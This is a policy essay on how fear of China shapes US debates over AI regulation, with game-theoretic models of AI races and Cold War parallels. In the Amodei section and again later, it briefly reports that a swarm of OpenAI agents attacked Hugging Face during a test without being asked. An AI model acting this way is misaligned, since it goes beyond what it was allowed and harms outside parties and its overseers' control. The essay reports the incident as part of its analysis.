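Researchers would need evidence about timing and motive to test whether the Americans provoked a race, ideally Chinese documents that cite American statements as the reason for a policy change. China's response to the chip rule of November 2026 may provide some. If China gives chipmakers more money and imposes new export restrictions, it will be responding as it did to earlier controls. If it creates a national laboratory for AGI and officials justify it by pointing to American plans for dominance, that would be what critics of the race story have warned about.

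## How competition with China is argued in debates on AI regulation

Senators voting on an AI bill seldom know whether Beijing is racing to AGI, but they have almost certainly heard that China will win if Congress restricts American companies. Opponents of a California AI safety bill made this argument in 2024, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, made it in September 2026, a day after the head of a leading AI company asked the industry to slow down.

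In full, the argument runs:

1. Regulation slows American AI developers.
2. China will not slow down.
3. A Chinese lead in AI would be worse than the harm that regulation would prevent.
4. Therefore, the United States should not regulate AI.

Speakers usually state one premise of the argument and leave listeners to infer the rest. Before a 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz said America should beat China by innovating, without "European-style regulations". David Sacks complained that Biden had imposed his AI order without asking whether China would do the same, and added "Obviously not." Both remarks appear in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University. Transformer quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as writing that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

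The conclusion also depends on the assumption that regulation would delay American companies long enough for them to lose their lead. "Regulation" can mean requiring a yearly report or banning the training of new models. If American models are about seven months ahead, as Epoch AI estimated in January 2026, a two-week delay won't let China overtake them, but a year's pause might.

### Does regulation slow American companies?

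Some rules, such as a pause on training, are meant to slow companies down. The best argument that milder rules also slow them down is that fifty states can each write their own. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told a Washington panel on 1 December 2026 that some laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports his warning that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most.

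Evidence from banking partly supports this argument. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened the rules for American banks, 90 per cent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some loans.

Abiri, who cites those figures, replies that the cost depends on how governments write and administer the rules. His best example is drug approval. The Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after a 1992 law and later reforms gave the agency fixed deadlines and more resources. Companies could then plan around a known timetable.

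This is good evidence that a well-run regulator is faster than a badly run one. But American AI companies now face hardly any federal review, so even a quick review would add time. Some of Abiri's other evidence is weaker. He presents a survey of institutional investors as early data on AI regulation, but the investors were talking about digital assets.

The objection about small businesses has little force against bills that exempt them. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill whose safety rules cover only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained the most powerful models. These companies would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). They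 can certainly afford auditors, but whether the audits would delay them too much depends on what happens when an auditor finds a problem.

### Would China keep going?

American law does not bind a laboratory in Hangzhou, and American officials would find it hard to check what that laboratory was doing. Chinese officials also dislike limits that could hold their country back. At Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, China's representative insisted that every country had an equal right to develop and use AI.

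China already regulates AI, in some ways more strictly than the United States does. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public. Abiri reports that Baidu held back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. That delay was nearly as long as the United States' lead over China in AI.

He also reports that regulators dropped a plan for blanket licensing to support the industry, and that most leading models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard. Because the Chinese rules are largely about political content, they show that Beijing will accept delay to protect the Party's control over information. They don't show whether it would also accept delay to keep AI itself under control.

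China's choice may also depend on what it is offered. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. If he is right, the second premise holds when the United States slows down alone but might not hold if the two countries negotiate.

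A six-month American delay might shrink the lead over China by less than six months, because Chinese laboratories learn from American models, partly by distilling them, and would have less to copy if American laboratories slowed down. The size of this effect is unknown, and it would disappear if Chinese companies no longer needed American models.

### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

The strongest case for the third premise concerns what the Chinese government could do with advanced AI, and how hard it would be to stop. Chinese citizens can't vote out the Communist Party if it misuses the technology, whereas Americans can vote out a president who does. In an essay on two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic similarly argues that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules. Senator Jim Banks made a military argument at a hearing in June 2026, saying that the leading nation would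 "command the high ground in military power" (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*).

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in one kind of model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He also sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

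Both sides tend to compare the two disasters, when the decision depends on how much a particular rule would change the chance of each. Let r be the amount by which a rule lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, and q the amount by which it raises the chance of a Chinese lead. If H is the harm from the catastrophe and C the harm from the Chinese lead, the rule is worth having when

r × H > q × C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that independent audits would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 5 to 4 per cent and raise the chance of a Chinese lead from 20 to 20.5 per cent. The first risk falls by one percentage point and the second rises by half a point, so rejecting the audits makes sense only if a Chinese lead would be more than twice as bad as the catastrophe. That is hard to believe if the catastrophe is human extinction, and easier if it is a cyberattack that costs a few billion dollars.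 A long pause could raise the chance of a Chinese lead by much more than audits would, so someone can consistently support audits and oppose a pause.

### SB 1047 and the lobbying groups

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer reports that a website funded by Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

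Newsom's main stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, so the veto doesn't prove that the slogan worked. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law by the same state senator. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

Campaigners then took the argument to a national audience. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran Facebook and television advertisements about protecting "America's competitive edge". Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, said a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". That August Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised more than $100 million to support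 candidates who favour the industry, and it opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

A voter would have trouble applying that last phrase to a bill, because it could describe either a ban on training new models, which would cause a real delay, or a law on chatbots for children, which would hardly affect the most advanced AI.

### The attempts to override state laws

Only Congress can override, or "preempt", state law. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill. Supporters warned that without it the country would lose the race to China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the ban "too blunt", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He wanted a federal standard that would make companies disclose how they test their models. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove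 the ban.

In November 2025 Trump asked Congress to try again in the annual defence bill. He posted that without one federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Republican leaders dropped the idea in December after Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors opposed it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) describes.

Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) notes that the administration again justified the order by citing competition with China. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, said that an executive order couldn't block the states, and promised that Florida would keep regulating.

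In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", which Republicans hoped to attach to popular bills on children's safety. The Obernolte-Trahan draft, which followed in June, would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, in exchange for federal audits of the largest developers. By late November none of these efforts had become law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

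The repeated failures are surprising given how many members of both parties say they want to beat China. One reason is that Trump's allies were asking states to give up their protections before Congress had written any of its own. In Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, summed up the main objection as "you can't preempt something with nothing".

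The case for a single standard also has little to do with China. One rulebook is cheaper to follow than fifty, whoever the rival is, and Congress could make that rulebook strict. Some Republicans even cite the speed of AI progress as an argument against the companies' position. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposes the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

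### Sanders and the Chinese scientists

At a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026, Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, called for more international cooperation on AI regulation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Kelly, of the American Edge Project, alleged a coordinated Chinese propaganda campaign to stop Americans building data centres, and said that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, posted that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

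Bessent's argument was a version of the third premise. Kelly instead focused on who would welcome regulation and ignored what it would do. Even if China wants fewer American data centres, that would not make Sanders wrong about safety. Governments do run propaganda campaigns, and a senator should know who he is meeting, but Kelly's charge also discourages meetings where Americans could learn whether Chinese scientists share their fears.

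According to Transformer, The Wall Street Journal reported the following week that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

### September 2026

In 2023 Amodei used the China argument himself, telling a Senate committee that a pause in American AI development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". But on 12 September 2026 he published an essay asking the industry to slow down.

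In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind about slowing AI development. AI systems have begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. He thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

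He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" would come if China refused to slow down, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

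Johnson answered on CNN the next day, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," as quoted in TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. He told NBC that he did want meaningful regulation, as long as it didn't smother American innovation, according to ABC Color's *Líder del Congreso de EEUU rechaza freno a la IA* (2026). Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports that two days later he said AI companies could regulate themselves.

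Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Johnson was rejecting the kind of regulation that most obviously causes delay, which is easier to argue against than outside evaluators.

Johnson also told CNN that it was "fine" if the companies wanted to slow down on their own. But if slowing down would let China overtake the United States, it would do so whether Congress or the companies made the choice. The most charitable reading is that he worried more about keeping control of the pace than about the pace itself. A company can speed up again within a week if China surges, while Congress might take years to repeal a bad law.

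In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thought the public should be wary of letting the industry regulate itself, even if Amodei's fears were genuine.

A moratorium did reach Congress later that month. Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day, as Trump was meeting Xi in Washington. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, sets out the House bill's terms:

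- A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would oversee advanced systems, defined at first as those trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations.
- Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such systems until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules.
- Superintelligence would remain illegal after that, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some reckless breaches.

By most estimates, GPT-4 had already passed 10²⁵ operations in 2023, so the pause would cover every leading American model. It has no end date, and a president who disliked the new department could prolong it by not hiring anyone. The China argument is strongest against this pause. Supporters of the bill can still reject the third premise by arguing that if nobody can control superintelligence, an American one is as dangerous as a Chinese one, and building it first brings no advantage.

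In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic had already postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

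Amodei still ruled out a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He accepts that China may not slow down and that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but does not think these are reasons for the United States to leave AI unregulated. He thinks the American lead is long enough to give up some of it for safety.

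By his own numbers, waiting 60 to 90 days for each of three generations of models would add up to six to nine months, roughly the whole American lead. The real loss would be smaller, since researchers could keep working by other means during the wait. But if Chinese companies didn't wait too, the United States could keep its lead under this policy for only a few generations, unless something else held China back.

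### Rivalry as a reason for restraint

Amodei wants to lengthen the American lead through the tighter chip controls he asked for in September and stronger protection against the theft of models. A longer lead would give American companies more time to spend on safety before China catches up. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on the original controls in Biden's White House and later joined Anthropic, had told the Senate in December 2025 that access to chips was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025)).

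However, chip controls don't require companies to use the time that way. Without safety rules as well, a longer lead may just result in more advanced American models. The controls may also give the United States more time now but lead to a stronger Chinese chip industry later.

Abiri doubts that any lead will last. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. These figures exaggerate how fast China was catching up, because scores bunch together once the best models approach the top of a test. Epoch AI's later estimate of the gap in months is a better guide, and it suggests China has stayed behind.

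If Abiri is right that leads in AI vanish quickly, deregulation would give the United States little lasting advantage. The safety case for chip controls would also be weaker, because it depends on a lasting lead. Without one, an American rule would delay a dangerous capability by only a few months, until a Chinese company built it.

His more original claim is that deregulation weakens national security even if it makes companies faster. He worries about cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation in the near term, then biological weapons that once required a state laboratory, and finally AGI that nobody can control. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, makes it harder for anyone to build a biological weapon, including China and terrorist groups. A country that scraps such checks to develop AI faster may help its enemies use its own models against it.

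Abiri's argument is most convincing for biological weapons, where the safeguards target the attacker. It is less clear for cybersecurity, because a rule that delays a model's release also delays the people who would use the model to repair their systems. The attack on Hugging Face still supports Abiri's general point, because American AI agents carried it out and China was not involved.

### After the midterms

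Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill would still need some Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate with every member voting. Even if all Democrats voted to override, they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. In September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on outside audits, and he still prefers what he calls "self-policing".

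The leading proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Lawmakers haven't agreed on which to combine. The superintelligence bills are still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce them.

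The effort to override state laws has changed direction. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewritten bill that would set a federal minimum, replace weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month. In his second essay, Amodei also calls for a federal minimum that states can exceed.

Chip controls have the most momentum. In late October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a woman close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang later acknowledged an affair with her. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes how the scandal strengthened a bipartisan push to add chip restrictions to the year-end defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Johnson and Hakeem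 Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, support adding restrictions.

Johnson therefore opposes a moratorium on AI because of China, but also backs tighter regulation of a large part of Nvidia's business. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, went further, using the scandal to argue for regulating the whole industry. She said Huang's actions showed "exactly why he cannot be trusted" to work without new laws. Fear of China has helped to block such rules, but it could help to pass them if other Democrats follow Warren.

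### What race talk does to public opinion

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's report on a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, includes an early experiment on arguments about AI competition with China. All participants read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some read only that, while the rest also read a short article with one of three messages: that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or that it could lead to such a war and people should use AI for the good of all humanity.

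Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

On average, people agreed weakly with both, and the articles changed their views little. The exception was the plain warning about war, which reduced support for military investment. The call to stay ahead had no clear effect.

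The experiment doesn't show that talk of a race is ineffective. Even the people who read no article had just read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment compared different arguments about a race and couldn't measure the effect of mentioning one. Its questions were also about military spending and cooperation, not safety rules for companies, and it took place four years before ChatGPT, which makes it weak evidence about voters in 2026. In a more useful test, researchers would describe the same safety bill to two randomly chosen groups and tell only one of them that the bill would help China.

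Polls show that Americans want caution on AI, but many of these polls don't mention China. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 per cent of respondents said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 per cent said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt that wants America to win the technology competition with China, so the sponsor had no obvious reason to want that result. But a large majority of respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

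In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64 per cent of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast". In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate, though some may have been thinking mainly of their electricity bills. Neither result shows how many voters would still want a slower pace if they believed that China would take the lead.

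## How belief in a race can produce an arms race

Many Americans who want AI to develop more slowly would presumably accept a slowdown if they knew China would slow down too. Some Chinese officials may feel the same way about the United States. But two governments that want to hold back can still race, because each must decide without knowing what the other will do.

### How much trust restraint needs

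Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. The table gives one government's payoff for each combination of choices. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| Government races | T = 3 | P = 2 |

Let p be the government's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. On average, holding back is worth pR + (1 − p)S, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back is at least as good when

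p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S)

The left side is what the government expects to gain from restraint if the rival is restrained too, and the right side is what it expects to lose if the rival races. Solving for p gives the least trust that makes restraint worthwhile:

p ≥ (P − S) ÷ ((R − T) + (P − S))

With these payoffs, the threshold is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. A government that puts the chance at 0.75 should hold back, because its expected payoff is 3 from restraint and 2.75 from racing.

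Now suppose its leaders come to believe that the winner in AI takes everything. Holding back alone looks much worse, so S falls from 0 to −4 and the threshold rises to 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86. The government trusts its rival as much as before, but it now expects only 2 from restraint, so it races. If the rival reasons the same way, each gets 2 instead of the 4 they could have had if both had held back.

Talk of this kind probably also lowers p, because it worsens the spiral of mutual suspicion. Each side then needs more trust than before but has less of it.

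The talk may also raise T, the payoff from racing alone, since a leader who expects AGI to bring lasting dominance has more to gain by getting there unopposed. With the original S, raising T from 3 to 3.8 raises the threshold to 0.91. If T rises above R, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. With T at 5, for example, racing yields 5 instead of 4 against a rival that holds back, and 2 instead of 0 against one that races. Even complete trust would not prevent a race then, because a government certain that its rival will hold back still does better by racing. Only a change in the payoffs would help, such as an agreement with inspections and penalties.

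Much of the argument about racing is about whether T is larger than R. Someone who expects the winner to control its AI and dominate the world will think T is larger, while someone who expects nobody to control superintelligence will think a country that races alone is likely to lose everything. When Trump says "whoever wins AI wins," he compares winning with losing and leaves out R.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which the winner gains a large advantage and a disaster would hit everyone. The competitors in the model deploy early, as if the risk did not exist, no matter how large the disaster would be.

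The assurance game helps to explain why. Suppose either country's racing could cause a disaster that harms both, and this danger lowers T, P and S by 3 each. P − S stays at 2, so a government that is sure its rival will race has as much reason to race as before. But R − T grows from 1 to 4, and the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.33. Shared danger therefore encourages restraint mainly when governments still think restraint is possible.

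In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a government is racing when its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a government avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. People who argue for racing usually assume that someone else is racing or soon will be. A rival that sees the government scrap its own rules and restrict foreign companies' access to chips has good evidence for assuming the same about that government.

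### Why a close race is a careless one

In the assurance game, a government either races or doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how careful competitors would be while racing to build the first powerful AI.

In the model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

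A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes JD Vance's worry that Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", which implies an e close to 1.

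Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by D. To overtake a leader with safety s, the other team must cut its own safety to just under s − D, which is then its chance of success. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is tempting when

s − D > s(1 − e), or s > D ÷ e

So the leader cuts its own safety to D ÷ e, the highest level at which the other team has no reason to overtake. If D ÷ e is more than 1, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result, and a lead of 0.2 shows how much enmity matters:

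| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The technology and the lead are the same in every row. If the leader in the middle row tried to keep its safety at 0.8, the team behind would overtake it, because that team could expect nearly 0.6 by overtaking and only 0.48 by accepting defeat.

Amodei wants tighter chip controls because a longer lead makes the leader safer. But the controls may also make the rivals more hostile. If the controls doubled both the lead, from 0.2 to 0.4, and enmity, from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4.

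### What rivals know about each other

One might expect better information to calm a race, but Armstrong and colleagues found that it often does the opposite. The race is safest when no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
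| Enmity 1, capabilities between 0 and 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities between 0 and 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so a reckless team wins only when both are weak. When the teams know both capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are strong. Which situation is worse depends on the enmity between the teams and on how much capability matters compared with taking risks.

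Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. The country with the better performance is now only more likely to win. With a performance lead of L, its chance is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−mL))

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1, 77 per cent when m is 6 and 98 per cent when m is 20.

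More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Two countries that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that open information is riskier than secrecy only when decisiveness (m) is high. In their main example, which has strong enmity, openness becomes riskier when m reaches about 6.

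They illustrate this with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | South Africa's nuclear programme (low risk) | Race for long-range missiles (high risk) |
| Capabilities public | Space race (high risk) | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (low risk) |

President Dwight Eisenhower, for example, gave the American satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then put its own satellite into orbit within four months. Four cases chosen to illustrate a model can't test it, but they show that the pattern has occurred.

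If a lead of a few months in AI would be decisive, as Aschenbrenner believed, m is high. Public tests show roughly how close the Chinese laboratories are. A close, decisive race with public information is the most dangerous combination in the model, and governments only have to believe the race is decisive to act as if it is.

Arbel and Tokson think the belief is wrong because knowledge about AI leaks to competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but those leads rest on factories and practical know-how. AI that improves itself could also make a lead last, though they expect shortages of hardware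 and electricity to slow that improvement. If they are right, m is lower than governments assume, and letting each side see the other's progress should make both safer.

### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1, or how decisive a race to AGI would be. The models can therefore be used to compare situations, but their percentages are not forecasts.

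They also treat each country as one competitor. But American companies race each other, and the leading laboratory's closest rival is usually another American one, since Chinese models are months behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's caution depends on its lead over its closest rival, so competition between American companies could cause most of the corner-cutting that executives blame on China. Enmity should be lower between these companies than between the two governments, which would partly offset the effect of the smaller lead.

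Safety doesn't always slow a competitor down. An army has little use for a drone that attacks its own side, and a company with an unreliable product loses customers. The models' trade-off between safety and speed is most realistic for dangers that stay hidden until after the race or fall mostly on other people.

According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster hurts all competitors equally. But many accidents would do the most harm to the country that caused them, which should make its government more careful. In the basic models, only the winner takes the final risk. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed the loser to run dangerous tests too, both sides became less careful, because each bore all the disadvantages of its own caution but shared the benefits. That version is closer to AI, where both countries put new systems into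 use all the time.

Everyone in the Armstrong model chooses once. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race that unfolds over time, in which a country can wait until it understands the technology better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the country that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a wide gap between the rivals makes this race safer when hostility is low but more dangerous when it is high. A desperate country that is some way behind may take a risky shortcut.

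The models' biggest omission, for a debate about rhetoric, is how leaders can change trust and enmity by what they say. The models treat both as fixed. The two governments could also negotiate.

### What each military says about the other

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, set out current American policy on military AI in a strategy memo of 9 January from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. He wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI does not behave exactly as its makers intended.

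Hegseth ordered several changes to speed things up:

- The armed forces should have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use".
- Seven flagship projects must show results within six months, including one on AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

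He listed testing and certification rules among the possible "blockers". In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this amounts to telling his department to choose a lower level of safety, s, to get a higher score. Governments rarely state that choice so openly. The memo doesn't abolish testing, though, and parts of it concern office work, such as giving three million staff access to chatbots.

Hegseth mentions "adversaries" but never names China, while other American officials have named it. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She said it would help overcome China's biggest advantage, its mass of ships, missiles and people. The Pentagon has told Congress in its annual reports that China's military intends to use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in American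 forces and strike them quickly.

Chinese officials describe the United States in a similar way. China's 2019 defence white paper accused the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority". It said China's forces risked being surprised by new technology and falling further behind by technological generation, and that "intelligent warfare" was approaching. At the Party congress in October 2022, Xi promised faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. The latest five-year plan continues that policy.

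China's military doesn't publish its operational doctrine, so outsiders depend on official documents like these and on articles by military scholars, who may be arguing for ideas that commanders have rejected. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) reports that some of these scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. American writers call much the same thing "hyperwar". Specialists in both countries have imagined a war that generals could not control, and each country has a reason to prepare for it in case the other does.

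Diplomats are more conciliatory. In 2021 China asked the major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, which it had accused the United States of pursuing. China gives up little by making such an appeal while it believes it is behind. On the American side, Annett argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military* that the growing emphasis on fast decisions tends to reduce attention to international norms.

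### Why nobody can count military AI

In the Cold War, satellites could photograph missile silos, and treaties could limit their number. AI has no equivalent that can be counted, because military and civilian systems look alike from outside and a new version can replace thousands of copies overnight. If Hegseth gets the 30-day updates he wants, a foreign estimate of American military AI could be out of date within a month.

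*AI and Arms Races*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, lists possible measures of who leads in AI, such as deployed systems, research spending and business adoption. The results are mixed but point to an American lead. Because there are many statistics and little agreement on which ones matter, an analyst can support almost any story by choosing among them carefully.

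Rendall and colleagues explain how this could lead to war. Tests of AI are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may both expect to win the same fight. One may also have secretly broken into the other's networks, so the victim would enter a crisis without knowing how weak its position was.

Even without a crisis, officials who can't count a rival's weapons have to guess. It is safer for a defence ministry to guess high, because wasting money on unneeded weapons is better than risking defeat in a war. If both countries' ministries do this, each will build more weapons than it would if it could see the other's forces.

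### The missile gap and the German bomb

In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped to convince the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. The United States Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. President Eisenhower doubted this, but the best evidence came from secret spy flights that he couldn't discuss in public. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing the "missile gap".

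By 1961 the Americans knew they were ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the true figures as 40 American missiles and 4 Soviet ones. The United States still built more than 1,000 by 1965. The programmes had money, factories and supporters in Congress by then, and few politicians wanted to tell voters that the country could manage with fewer missiles. The Soviet Union began a huge build-up of its own and overtook the American total around 1970. The false belief in a missile gap helped to start this race, though the Soviet Union also had other reasons to build, including its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis.

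Fear of a German atomic bomb changed history even more. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany appeared to be interested in uranium. American scientists built their bomb partly because they thought they were racing some of the best physicists in the world.

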